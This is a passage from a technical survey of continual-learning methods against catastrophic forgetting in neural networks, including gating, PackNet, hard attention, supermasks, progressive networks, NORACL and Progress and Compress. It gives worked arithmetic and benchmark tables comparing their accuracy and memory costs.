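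These small overlaps add up over a long sequence of tasks. Each later task leaves a given weight between two gated units untouched with probability 0.96, so n later tasks leave a fraction 0.96ⁿ of the first task's weights of this kind untouched. The image pixels and output units have no gates, so a weight attached to one of them is used whenever the gated unit at its other end is active. Each task therefore uses 20% of these weights, and the untouched fraction is 0.8ⁿ.

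| First task's weights | Untouched after 9 more tasks | Untouched after 99 more tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two gated layers | 69% | 1.8% |
| Next to the pixels or the outputs | 13% | Almost none |

These figures show how many weights a later task could train, not how much that training would damage earlier learning. With ten tasks, gating alone still worked very well, so the network can evidently tolerate considerable overlap. After 100 tasks, though, almost everything the network learned on the first task is at risk unless another mechanism protects it.

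### Gating with a weight penalty

Masse and colleagues therefore combined gating with Synaptic Intelligence or EWC, whose penalties protect the most important weights where tasks overlap. They tested the combination on 100 Permuted MNIST tasks, using a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units and one shared head. They also divided ImageNet, with its images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, into 100 tasks of ten classes each. These tasks also shared ten output units, so each unit stood for a different class in each task. They trained the lower layers of the image network on CIFAR beforehand and then kept them fixed.

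Two further versions used the task label more simply. In one, the label was an extra input to the hidden layers. The other also divided the network into five fixed, separate parts, each used for 20 tasks. The table gives average accuracy over all the tasks learned.

| Method | Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | Permuted MNIST, 100 tasks | ImageNet, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 52.5% | 19.1% | 10.5% |
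| Gating alone | 97.1% | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| EWC alone | 95.3% | 70.8% | 11.6% |
| Synaptic Intelligence alone | 97.0% | 82.3% | 12.3% |
| Synaptic Intelligence, label as input | – | 89.6% | 42.7% |
| Synaptic Intelligence, label and five parts | – | 93.1% | 40.0% |
| Synaptic Intelligence and gating | – | 95.4% | 50.7% |
| EWC and gating | – | 95.4% | 52.4% |

On Permuted MNIST, gating alone matched Synaptic Intelligence after ten tasks but was 21 percentage points behind after 100, as expected from the overlap arithmetic. Combining the two worked far better than either method alone. After 500 tasks, the combination still scored 90.7%, compared with 54.9% for Synaptic Intelligence.

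The review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) calls it surprising that gating alone cannot compete with methods such as Synaptic Intelligence. Gating alone did fall short on the long MNIST sequence, but on ImageNet it scored more than twice as high as either penalty alone. The penalties were at a disadvantage on ImageNet because the network received no task label and had to use each output unit for 100 different classes.

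The task label accounts for much of gating's apparent benefit. On 100 Permuted MNIST tasks, gating raised the score of Synaptic Intelligence by 13.1 points, but adding the label as an input had already raised it by 7.3. On ImageNet, gating raised the score from 42.7% to 50.7% in the fairer comparison. With a separate head for each task and no gating, EWC scored 54.9% and Synaptic Intelligence 51.1%, against a ceiling of 56.5% for networks that learned each task from scratch. Masse and colleagues object that separate heads require an output unit for every class the network might ever meet. Still, when separate heads are practical, these results give little reason to add gates.

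The third test used a recurrent network with 256 memory cells, which store information about earlier inputs. It learned 20 tasks from neuroscience experiments, in which it watched moving dots and had to respond in one of eight directions or withhold a response. Some tasks contradict each other. For example, one requires a response in the direction of motion, and another requires the opposite direction. Synaptic Intelligence with the task label as an input averaged 80.0% and scored 43.1% on its worst task. Replacing the label input with gating raised the average to 98.2% and the worst score to 92.9%. Training by trial and error, with importances based on changes in reward, gave 96.4%. The experiment shows that the label helps more when it controls gates than when it is an extra input. It does not show how much the penalty contributes, because Masse and colleagues tested neither gating alone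 nor the penalty alone on these tasks.

### Why the two methods help each other

As importances accumulate in a network without gates, its weights become progressively harder to change. Masse and colleagues found that the weights moved less on each new permutation and that the network learned it less accurately. With gating, an average weight between the hidden layers is used in only four of 100 tasks, so many weights keep a low importance and remain free to change.

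Masse and colleagues checked this on the 100th permutation. Gating reduced the average importance of the weights between the two hidden layers from 0.076 to 0.026. These weights moved almost seven times as far with gating as without it, but the product of movement and importance was about a sixth as large, because learning had shifted to weights that earlier tasks hardly needed.

Closing more gates reduces the overlap between tasks but also leaves each task a smaller working network. In these tests, accuracy on 100 permutations peaked with 80% to 87% of the units off, though the best value depends on network size and the number of tasks.

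### PackNet: keeping the largest weights

Masse and colleagues select units at random, regardless of which units are useful or which earlier tasks resemble the new one. They acknowledge that their method therefore probably does not support transfer. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) chooses a task's weights by size after training.

1. Train the network on the task.
2. In every layer, set the smallest 50% or 75% of the task's weights to zero. This is called pruning.
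3. Retrain the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy.
4. Freeze them, and store a mask that records which weights the task uses.
5. Train the next task using the pruned weights, with the frozen ones active but unable to change. Then repeat from step 2, pruning only the new task's weights.

If a filter has 25 weights and pruning removes 15, ten remain for the first task. The second task trains the other 15 while also using the first ten. If pruning then removes five of the 15, the second task uses 20 weights, ten of its own and ten from the first task. When the network performs the first task again, that task's mask switches off every weight except the original ten, so the output is exactly what it was before the second task.

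Like a progressive network, PackNet lets later tasks use what earlier ones learned without affecting the earlier ones, but it has no separate columns. It also freezes the biases and batch normalisation statistics after the first task, which avoids the hidden source of forgetting that can affect progressive networks.

Mallya and Lazebnik started with a VGG network trained on ImageNet and added bird, car and flower classification tasks in every possible order. PackNet pruned 75% of the weights after each task. The table gives error rates.

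| Task | Frozen network, new classifier | Learning without Forgetting | PackNet | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 39.2% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 36.8% | 30.4% | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| Cars | 56.4% | 23.0% | 15.8% | 14.0% |
| Flowers | 20.5% | 15.2% | 9.8% | 8.7% |

PackNet's error was within 2.5 percentage points of that of separate networks on every task. Its ImageNet error rose from 28.4% to 30.9% during the first pruning and did not increase further as other tasks were added. Under Learning without Forgetting, errors on old tasks rose with each new one.

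A new task often needs few weights of its own. When Mallya and Lazebnik added one task to a half-pruned network and then pruned 90% of the new weights, the error on birds rose only from 24.1% to 24.7%. The task had changed only 5% of the network and otherwise used the frozen ImageNet weights. Limiting the number of new weights can even reduce error. In ResNet-50, a more compact network, PackNet had a lower error on flowers than a separate network (7.1% versus 8.5%), probably because the separate network overfitted the 2,040 training images.

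### Hard attention to the task: learning the gates

PackNet has to fix the pruning percentage in advance, although some tasks need far more of the network than others. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, instead learn a gate for every unit along with the weights. The gate of unit i on task t is

$$a_i^t = \sigma\big(s\, e_i^t\big)$$

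where e is a learned number, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and s controls how sharp the gate is. During each pass through the data, s rises from nearly zero to a maximum, usually 400. Suppose e is 0.05 for one unit and −0.05 for another. At the start, both gates are about 0.5, so gradients can reach both units and change their gates. At s = 400 the first gate is practically 1 and the second practically 0. Serrà and colleagues found that this schedule left the gates' own gradients too weak, so they also rescale those gradients.

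After each task, the method records the highest value that each unit's gate has reached on any task so far. Call this A_i. When a later task trains the weight from unit j to unit i, the method multiplies its gradient by

$$1 - \min(A_i, A_j)$$

If earlier tasks used both units, this factor is 0 and the weight cannot change. If they used only one of them, the factor is 1 and the weight can change freely. This does not affect the earlier tasks, because their gates switch off the unit at the other end. Intermediate gate values allow some change, and therefore some forgetting.

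Without a further constraint, the first task could claim the whole network. Serrà and colleagues add a penalty on open gates, but charge the new task only for units that no earlier task has used:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i a_i^t\,(1 - A_i)}{\sum_i (1 - A_i)}$$

The method penalises the use of fresh units but not the reuse of units that already belong to an old task, so a fresh unit has to lower the loss enough to outweigh its penalty. In a separate compression test, the method kept 1% of the network for MNIST and 21% for CIFAR-100, so the amount adapts to the difficulty of the task.

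In their main experiment, Serrà and colleagues trained networks of 7.1 million parameters each on eight image datasets in random order. They scored each method on a scale where 0 means as good as joint training and −1 means no better than chance. If chance is 10% and joint training reaches 90%, an accuracy of 70% scores −0.25. Hard attention scored −0.06, progressive networks −0.11, EWC −0.25 and plain training −0.66.

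Serrà and colleagues call this score a forgetting ratio and say that their method cuts forgetting by 45% compared with progressive networks. But progressive networks cannot forget, so their lower score must come from learning the tasks less well, which is likely when a fixed number of parameters is divided among eight columns. The result is therefore better evidence that learned gates use a network efficiently than that they reduce forgetting.

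On 100 Permuted MNIST tasks, with equally long training, Masse and colleagues measured 93.0% accuracy for hard attention, which learns its gates, and 95.8% for random gates combined with the Synaptic Intelligence penalty. Random gates alone did much worse than both. Masse and colleagues suggest that adding a penalty could improve hard attention too.

### Masks over weights that never change

A mask can do all the learning itself. Piggyback, a 2018 method, takes a pretrained network, leaves its weights alone and learns a separate mask for each new task. SupSup, the method in *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020), does the same with a network whose weights are random and have never had any training. The output for task t is

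$$p = f(x,\; W \odot M_t)$$

where W holds the fixed weights and M_t is a list of zeros and ones.

Random weights can solve a task if a mask selects which of them to use. For example, a unit might receive an input of 1 through each of four random weights: 2.3, −0.8, 0.7 and 1.4. If one task requires an output of 3, a mask can keep the first and third weights, and if another requires 1.5, a mask can keep the first and second. A layer with a million weights has 2 to the power of a million possible masks, and some of them work well.

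To find a good mask, SupSup gives each weight a score and uses only the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 10%. This selection step has no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually does not change which weights are selected. Training therefore passes the gradient through the step unchanged and adjusts the scores instead of the weights. According to the paper, this takes about as much computation as ordinary training and performs competitively with it.

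Forgetting is impossible because the weights don't change. But *ImpressLearn* (2022) points out that learning each task's mask independently also prevents transfer. Two masks may select the same weight, yet nothing learned for one task helps with the next. It therefore builds masks for new tasks by combining a fixed set of earlier ones.

| Method | How it chooses a task's part | What it freezes | What a new task can use |
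|---|---|---|---|
| Random gating | By chance | Nothing | Any weight between its open gates |
| PackNet | Largest weights after training | All weights kept for earlier tasks | Frozen weights and free ones |
| Hard attention | Gates learned during training | Weights between units used earlier | Any unit, at no cost if used before |
| Piggyback and SupSup | Learned mask | Every weight, from the start | Any fixed weight |

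### When the wrong part is kept

Training with a weight penalty can partly correct a poor estimate of importance, because a strong enough gradient can still move a weight. With freezing, a task permanently loses any weights the method fails to keep, and if the method freezes more weights than the task needs, later tasks cannot change them.

PackNet's rule is crude because it selects weights by size alone, regardless of how active their input units are. A weight of 0.01 on a unit with an activity of 100 contributes 1 to the next layer, while a weight of 0.5 on a unit with an activity of 0.1 contributes only 0.05, yet the rule discards the first. Retraining repairs much of the damage, which is probably why the method works so well.

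Mallya and Lazebnik also tried removing whole filters, ranked by their estimated effect on the loss. They could remove only about 30% before ImageNet accuracy suffered badly, and 3,730 of the 4,000 filters removed came from the layers near the output. Ranking filters by their effect on the old task therefore left too few free weights in the lower layers, where a new task needs to learn its own visual features. The error on birds was 35.7%, compared with 24.2% when they pruned individual weights and 36.8% when they trained only a new classifier.

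Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, look for a better ranking in game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributes. Here the members are filters and the winnings are the network's performance V. Adding the filters one at a time in a random order π, the value of filter i is its average contribution when its turn comes:

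$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(S_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - V(S_i^\pi)\big]$$

where S is the set of filters that came before it. An absent filter outputs its average activity, so the next layer still receives a signal of normal size.

Suppose a network scores 50% with no filters. Filters A and B detect the same edge, so having either or both adds 30 points, while filter C always adds 12. Removing one filter at a time makes A and B look worthless, because each can replace the other. Their Shapley values are 15 each, since each comes before the other in half of the orders, and C's value is 12. But ranking filters by Shapley value may not identify the best group. If only two filters can be kept, keeping the two highest-ranked means keeping A and B, which score 80%, although A and C would score 92%.

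The exact calculation takes far too long. Vahedifar and colleagues tried it on Permuted MNIST and had finished only 30% after a week on four GPUs. They therefore sample random orders of the filters, skip the early part of each order, where too few filters are present for the network to work, and stop sampling a filter once it is clear whether it belongs in the selected group. They then freeze the top filters, which later tasks can use but not change.

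Neither the Shapley method nor Winning SubNetworks, a 2022 method that learns weights and masks together, showed any forgetting on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with labels. When each task could use half of the network, the Shapley method scored 79.8% and Winning SubNetworks 64.0%. With 3% per task, the scores were 71.7% and 59.7%. Without forgetting in either method, the gap must come from how well each task's part of the network worked to begin with.

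Vahedifar and colleagues say that this comparison isolates the benefit of Shapley values, but the methods also differ in that one selects whole filters after training and the other selects individual weights during training. The reported numbers also need some caution, because the paper gives two accuracies, 41.30% and 39.42%, for its method on what appears to be the same class-incremental ImageNet test. Ranking the same filters by a simpler measure, or at random, would show more clearly what the Shapley calculation adds. Training on CIFAR-100 took 62 minutes with the Shapley calculation and 25 minutes with EWC.

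In their unsuccessful variants, letting just 1% to 5% of the frozen weights change caused large drops in accuracy, and preventing new tasks from using frozen filters also made the results substantially worse. It therefore mattered both to protect the frozen weights and to share them with new tasks.

### Choosing what to share

Sharing can also fail to help, because an old part may be of little use to a new task. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*, note that Piggyback, hard attention and SupSup have no explicit mechanism for transfer. Hard attention, for example, does not penalise reuse, but it also does not check which earlier task is similar. Their method finds the most similar earlier task and starts the new one by aligning its gradient with that task's part of the network. It also updates the old tasks' classification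 layers, so that learning a new task can improve performance on an old one.

Żurek, Faber and colleagues (2026), in *TSN-Affinity*, apply a similar idea to agents that learn from recordings of expert behaviour. Before training on a new task, they run each earlier task's part of the network on the new recordings and measure how well it predicts the expert's actions. If the best match is good enough, they add the new task to that network, where it can use the frozen weights. Otherwise they give it a fresh copy of the network. This improved performance across tasks, mainly on Atari games. Transfer between tasks for a simulated robot arm was harder.

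Setting a weight's gradient to zero does not always freeze the weight, because optimisers such as Adam also use past gradients to compute updates. Żurek and colleagues therefore restored the protected weights to their old values after every training step. Masse and colleagues avoided the problem in their gated networks by resetting the optimiser between tasks.

### Where the task signal comes from

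In most of the experiments above, the system received the task label and used it to select the gates or mask. Their results therefore apply only to task-incremental learning, or to domain-incremental tests made easier by the label. Without a label, the system has to infer the task, which van de Ven and colleagues say has proved difficult.

A simple approach is to try every mask and choose the most confident answer. PackNet would have to run the whole network once for each task, because changing the mask changes the features in every layer. SupSup has a quicker method. It starts with an equal mixture of all k masks, giving each a coefficient α of 1/k, and computes

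$$p(\alpha) = f\Big(x,\; W \odot \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i M_i\Big)$$

SupSup then measures the entropy of the output, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when the probabilities are even. With four possible answers, the entropy is 1.39 if all are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. SupSup uses the gradient of the entropy with respect to the coefficients to select the mask that would reduce the entropy fastest. This takes one forward and one backward pass, however many masks there are.

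The method assumes that the right mask gives the most confident output. But neural networks can be confident about inputs unlike any they have trained on, so the wrong mask may be chosen. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) addresses this by training each mask both to classify its own task's images and to recognise images from outside the task. The system can then work without a task label at test time, including in class-incremental tests.

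No one sets the gates in a person's brain by hand, so *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2022) studied how a network could learn its own gates. The model has two units that signal the current task, each connected to every hidden unit. During a task, a strong positive connection from that task's unit keeps a hidden unit active, while a strong negative one pushes the hidden unit's total input below zero, so it outputs nothing.

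This network learned to divide its hidden units between two tasks when it trained on them mixed together, but it forgot the first task when it trained on them one after the other. The researchers then set the connections by hand so that each hidden unit received a positive signal in one task and a negative signal in the other, which was enough to prevent forgetting without a penalty on the remaining weights.

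To replace the hand-set gates, they added a Hebbian training step, which strengthens the connections between a task unit and the hidden units that carry information relevant to that task. The division of units then develops during training. The rule learns only which units to open for a task. The network still relies on a signal to identify the task and does not infer it.

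## Why protection becomes costly as tasks accumulate

Preventing forgetting creates three problems that grow with every task. A network that adds weights for each task needs more and more memory. A network of fixed size runs out of weights that later training can change. And when old weights can change little or not at all, training on one task helps much less with the others. Most methods reduce one of these problems by making another worse.

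### Growing networks

A Progressive Neural Network adds a column of layers for each task and connects it to all the earlier columns. If the columns are equally wide and the connections are direct, column k has one weight matrix of its own in each layer above the first, plus k − 1 more for the features of earlier columns. With K tasks, each of these layers has 1 + 2 + … + K = K(K + 1)/2 matrices in total, compared with K for separate networks without connections.

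Rusu and colleagues replaced the direct connections with adapters, which compress the features of all earlier columns before passing them on. By the matrix sizes in their paper, the number of lateral weights in a new column still grows with the number of earlier columns, although they state that adapters keep it to about the size of the first column. If every layer has n units, the compressing matrix V has n rows and (k − 1)n columns, so it has as many weights as the direct connections it replaces. The adapter then needs another n × n matrix to pass the result to the new column.

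| Tasks | Matrices per layer, separate networks | Direct connections | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 64 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,275 | 1,324 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 5,149 |

Compressing the features to fewer than n numbers would make the adapters smaller, but V would still widen with every column. The number of parameters grows quadratically, as stated in an appendix to the same paper.

The growth is already severe at 50 tasks. The progressive network that Schwarz and colleagues trained on the 50 Omniglot alphabets had 108 million parameters, many of them in the connections between columns. This was 19 times as many as 50 separate networks combined, which scored slightly higher. Computation also grows, because a column needs the features of all its predecessors to produce an answer.

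### Unused capacity in later columns

A progressive network seems to need only part of the capacity it adds. Rusu and colleagues used a Fisher-based measure to estimate how much each feature influenced the actions of Atari agents with two, three and four columns. As the number of columns rose, the agents relied on a smaller proportion of the feature maps in earlier columns. They also relied on fewer feature maps in the newest column, and the total influence of that column's feature maps fell. Rusu and colleagues suggest adding smaller columns or pruning the connections.

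The fall in total influence is weak evidence of waste, because the measure divides a fixed total among the columns, so each column's share tends to shrink as more are added. The concentration of influence in fewer feature maps is stronger evidence, though results from four columns can't show what would happen with 50.

Pruning a fixed percentage of the lateral weights would not stop the quadratic growth either. Removing 90% of these weights from a network with 100 columns would leave the equivalent of 595 matrices per layer, about six times the 100 that separate networks need. To avoid quadratic growth, each new column would have to connect to a limited number of earlier ones.

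### Fixed networks fill up

PackNet prunes the network after each task and freezes the weights it keeps, so the network stays the same size but has fewer free weights after every task. If each task keeps a quarter of the weights that are still free, the fraction left after t tasks is 0.75ᵗ. The first task then gets 25% of the weights and the tenth gets 1.9%, which leaves 5.6% free.

The network fills much sooner when each task keeps a larger share of the weights. Żurek and colleagues reserved half of the available weights for each Atari game, which would occupy 96.9% of a single network after five games if no weights were shared between games.

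*A continual learning survey* (2019) points out that a larger network fills at the same rate if the pruning percentage stays the same. Each task does get more weights, but the benefit is small. If each task takes a quarter of the free weights and needs some minimum number of them, doubling the size of the network postpones the shortage by only log 2 / log(4/3), or about 2.4 tasks. Giving every task an equal share of the whole network would avoid this, but it requires knowing the number of tasks in advance.

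A full network can still learn a new task if its frozen weights already provide suitable features, but the network learned those features without regard to later tasks. *A Study on Efficiency in Continual Learning Inspired by Human Learning* (2020) measured how many extra weights this requires by comparing PackNet with a network trained on all tasks together. To reach the same accuracy, PackNet needed up to 3.32 times as many weights on MNIST and usually more than twice as many on CIFAR-10. PackNet's disadvantage grew when it had to leave more of the network free for future tasks.

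The masks themselves take up little space in PackNet. Mallya and Lazebnik report about 17 megabytes for one added task and 34 for three, with a network of 537 megabytes. Three added tasks need only twice the space of one because each task uses all the weights frozen before it, so the system only has to record which task first used each weight. One bit per weight can distinguish two tasks, and two bits can distinguish four.

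Methods that learn masks over fixed weights, such as Piggyback and SupSup, do not run out of capacity, because each mask can select from all the weights. But the masks are independent, so each task needs one bit per weight, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. With 16-bit weights, the masks for 16 tasks take up as much space as the model. Compression can roughly halve the size of the masks if each keeps only 10% of the weights.

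### Weight penalties leave less room for each new task

A weight penalty needs neither columns nor masks, and with a single running total of importances its storage stays constant. It still limits what later tasks can learn. Take one weight, and let the loss of each task t be half the squared distance from that task's best value, c_t, so that every importance is 1. With λ = 1 and Huszár's single penalty, training on task t gives

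$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\,(c_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

The weight moves halfway to the second task's best value, a tenth of the way to the tenth's and a hundredth of the way to the hundredth's. It always ends up at the average of the best values so far, which is also what joint training would find. So the difficulty here arises because one weight cannot suit a hundred different tasks, not because of the penalty.

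In online EWC, a decay factor of 0.95 ensures that the weight moves at least 5% of the way to the new task's best value, but it also makes the network gradually forget the old tasks.

A network with many weights can put off the problem. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, show by how much, extending a derivation by the original EWC team. In their model, each task is to memorise the answer y to one random input pattern. A hidden layer of M units with fixed random incoming weights turns the pattern into a list of activities x, whose squares add up to about 1. Only the output weights W learn. Each task adds an importance of 1/M to every output weight, which makes the total about t/M by task t. Minimising the squared error plus the penalty then gives

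$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \frac{1}{1 + t/M}\,\big(y_t - W_{t-1}x_t\big)\,x_t^\top$$

Training removes a fraction 1/(1 + t/M) of the error on the new pattern. With 1,000 hidden units, this fraction is 99% for the tenth task, 50% for the thousandth and 10% for the nine-thousandth. Once the tasks far outnumber the units, the fraction is roughly M/t, so it falls in proportion to 1/t, as it did with a single weight. Doubling the width doubles the number of tasks the network can learn before the fraction drops to a given level. This is a much larger gain than PackNet gets from extra weights with a fixed pruning percentage.

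Real tasks are more varied than random patterns. If two tasks have much in common, the old weights may already suit the new one, and a penalty on changing them does little harm. Schwarz and colleagues found this in reinforcement learning. On a series of similar 3D mazes, earlier training helped an agent with online EWC learn a new maze, though less than it helped an agent without a penalty. On Atari games, which differ much more from one another, EWC hurt learning of new games. The table gives the score on a new game as a percentage of what an agent reached when it trained on that game alone.

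| Earlier games | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 55% | 53% | 53% | 50% | 54% |
| Online EWC | 53% | 53% | 49% | 50% | 57% |
| No penalty | 117% | 125% | 117% | 105% | 98% |

The agents with EWC lost almost half their score after a single earlier game, and four more games made little difference. This hardly supports Schwarz and colleagues' explanation that the accumulation of penalties caused the loss. The penalty may have been too strong for tasks this different. Masse and colleagues' test on 100 Permuted MNIST tasks is better evidence of accumulation, because the weights moved less with each new task.

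### Adding units when the network is full

Raghunathan and colleagues respond to the shrinking share by letting the network grow, but only when it seems to need more room. Their method, NORACL, adds units to a hidden layer when two conditions hold at once:

- The layer's effective dimension, which is the proportion of its units that produce independent patterns of activity, exceeds 90% of its value at the end of the previous task.
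- At least three quarters of the layer's weights have a Fisher value on the current task above a running average from earlier tasks.

A new unit starts with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so adding it does not change the network's output. Its weights also start with zero importance, so the penalty does not constrain them.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in the model with random patterns, the old output weights then do not change and the new units learn the new pattern. The old answers can still change, because a new unit also responds to old patterns and affects the output once its outgoing weight is no longer zero. In a trained network, the damage seems to be small. When Raghunathan and colleagues removed the units added during one Permuted MNIST task, accuracy on earlier tasks barely changed.

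On ten Permuted MNIST tasks, a network that grew to 49,200 parameters scored 79.4%, while a fixed network with 54,900 scored 73.3%. Both used EWC. On five tasks with rotated digits, the growing network needed 42,900 parameters to match the fixed one. Performance depends heavily on when and where the units are added. Adding the same number to every layer at each task gave only 53.8% on Permuted MNIST, even though the network grew to 75,600 parameters.

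In a longer test with 50 permutations, NORACL started with two layers of 32 units and finished at about 48%, ahead of both a fixed network of its starting size and one of about its final size. This is still poor, and Raghunathan and colleagues expect a large fixed network to do better.

The 50-task test is also weak evidence about the 1/t rule. The derivation sums the importances, but the experiments use a moving average that multiplies the old importances by 0.9 at each task. By the end, the first task's contribution is about 0.6% of its original size. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from weak protection of the early tasks rather than a shortage of free weights.

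NORACL also brings back the need for extra memory. In the model with random patterns, the hidden layer grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

### A limit for every method

Some growth in memory may be unavoidable. In *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) proved that any continual learner needs memory that grows in proportion to the number of tasks, whatever form its solutions take. They used communication complexity, the study of how many bits one party must send another to solve a problem. The memory a learner carries from old tasks to new ones is like a message between the parties, and if it is too small, it cannot contain everything needed later.

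The bound describes the worst case, so tasks that share much of their structure may need less memory. It also applies to a learner that sees each task only once. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs far less memory if it can make several passes through the whole sequence, and the number of passes grows only logarithmically with the number of tasks. But repeated passes require the old tasks' data, which the methods considered here are meant to do without.

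### Progress and Compress

Progress and Compress, the method for which Schwarz and colleagues developed online EWC, uses two columns of fixed size, however many tasks it learns. The knowledge base stores what the system has learned so far, and the active column learns the current task. Training alternates between two phases.

1. In the progress phase, the knowledge base stays frozen. The active column learns the new task without any penalty and can use the knowledge base's features through lateral connections.
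2. In the compress phase, the active column stays frozen. The knowledge base learns to reproduce its outputs on the new task, while online EWC protects the earlier tasks.

The loss in the compress phase combines distillation with a weight penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{active}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\big)\big] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \gamma F^*_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

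p denotes each column's output probabilities, and θ denotes the knowledge base's weights. The anchors θ* and the decayed importances γF* come from the earlier tasks.

This arrangement lets the system learn a new task at full speed. After the system had trained on five other Atari games, an active column reset to random weights still did better on a new game than an agent trained on that game alone. But that result comes before compression, when the knowledge base has to fit every task into a fixed number of weights under a growing penalty. The shortage of capacity therefore now affects storage instead of learning.

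On the 50 alphabets, Progress and Compress scored 70.3% after one pass through the sequence, about the same as online EWC alone. After five passes it scored 82.8%, almost four points more than online EWC. Separate networks still did better after a single pass, but they used almost nine times as many parameters as Progress and Compress, which needed 659,000. On six Atari games, each visited five times, the knowledge base did much better than the alternatives on several and about equally well or slightly worse on the rest.

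The method uses much less memory than a progressive network but does not guarantee that old outputs stay the same. It also needs a second round of training for every task.

### Low-rank connections

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a large matrix of trainable weights with the product of two thin matrices, A and B. For a layer of width d, A is d × r and B is r × d, where the rank r is much smaller than d. The product AB is d × d, but training adjusts only 2dr weights. With a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million.

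This saving restricts AB, which can pass on only r independent combinations of its d inputs. Researchers mostly use the technique to fine-tune large models. They keep the original weight matrix W frozen, let the layer compute with W + AB, and train only A and B.

Kushawaha and colleagues used low-rank matrices of this kind for the gated lateral connections in their progressive network. The network's layers are 400 units wide, so a rank of 8, for example, would reduce each connection from 160,000 weights to 6,400. The total still grows quadratically, because each column has a connection from every earlier one, but it grows much more slowly. With 100 columns at this rank, each layer would have as many weights as 298 full matrices, compared with 5,050 for direct connections and 100 for separate networks.

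Over 12 robot tasks, the low-rank network stayed close in size to separate policies, while the standard progressive network grew rapidly. The low-rank network also had the highest success rate of the three, so the loss of information in its connections did no visible harm.

The gated connections also let researchers measure how much of a column's signal comes from elsewhere. In a column that learned to close a box with a real robot arm, 80% of the signal came from earlier columns and the rest from its own layers. This fits the finding that later columns in the Atari agents used less of their capacity, although a large signal is not necessarily an important one. Kushawaha and colleagues made every new column the same size, but smaller ones might save more memory.

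### Sharing parts between tasks

Similar tasks could share frozen weights and so use up the network more slowly. Żurek and colleagues tested this by varying how similar a new task must be to an earlier one to share its copy of the network.

The best results in these experiments involved little sharing between tasks. On five Atari games, the highest average score, 89.7% of the target, came from a version that created four copies of the network. A version that compared the network's internal features scored 89.6% with five copies, one for each game. On three robot-arm tasks, the best version created three copies.

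Placing unlike games in the same copy often lowered the score. Two thresholds that produced two copies gave 81.9%, and a version that put all five games into one copy gave 73.4%. Sharing a copy was not always harmful, however, as another threshold that produced two copies gave 88.5%. A simpler version that kept a single copy and did not try to match similar games scored 87.5%. Scores for the same method varied by six to eight points between runs, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that the benefit of extra copies justifies the memory they use.

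*SPARS* (Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar, 2026) shares one frozen region among all tasks. After each task, it adds the most important weights to the region, applies an EWC-style penalty to weights next to them in the same image filter, and leaves the rest free to change. Different tasks often depend on the same weights, so the region grows more slowly than the number of tasks. After ten tasks built from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the frozen and penalised weights together made up at most 27% of the network.

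The network keeps capacity for new tasks but loses isolation's usual guarantee that learning them won't change its answers on old ones. No mask switches off the free weights when the network runs an old task, so training them can affect the output. In the class-incremental test, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by about 15 points on average.

It is also unclear how much the frozen region helps. When Aldaajani and colleagues increased the number of weights selected after each later task from 100,000 to 700,000, accuracy stayed at about 36% and forgetting fell by only one point. The learning rate was 0.00001 for the shared layers and 0.9 for the classifier, so even the shared weights that were not frozen may have changed very little.

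## The methods compared on the same tests

The scores in the previous sections come from different networks, datasets and searches over λ, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, with similar networks and training schedules for every method. They used Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100 in all three settings.

On the CIFAR photographs, every method used the same convolutional layers, which the researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen, so forgetting could occur only in the layers above. The researchers tuned the penalty strength for EWC and Synaptic Intelligence, and the share of closed gates for context-dependent gating. The separate networks, one per task, together had as many parameters as one shared network. Replay stored 100 images per class, which is under 2% of the digit images but a fifth of the photographs.

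The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over all tasks. A dash means that the method needs the task label.

| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-100, task | CIFAR-100, domain | CIFAR-100, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (plain training) | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
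| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Context-dependent gating | 99.1 | – | – | 69.9 | – | – |
| Separate networks | 99.6 | – | – | 76.8 | – | – |
| Replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Ceiling (joint training) | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

When given the task label, every method scores within a point of the ceiling on the digits, so that test hardly separates them. On the photographs, Learning without Forgetting does best and matches joint training. Separate networks, replay and EWC are roughly tied about two points below it, followed by Synaptic Intelligence and then gating.

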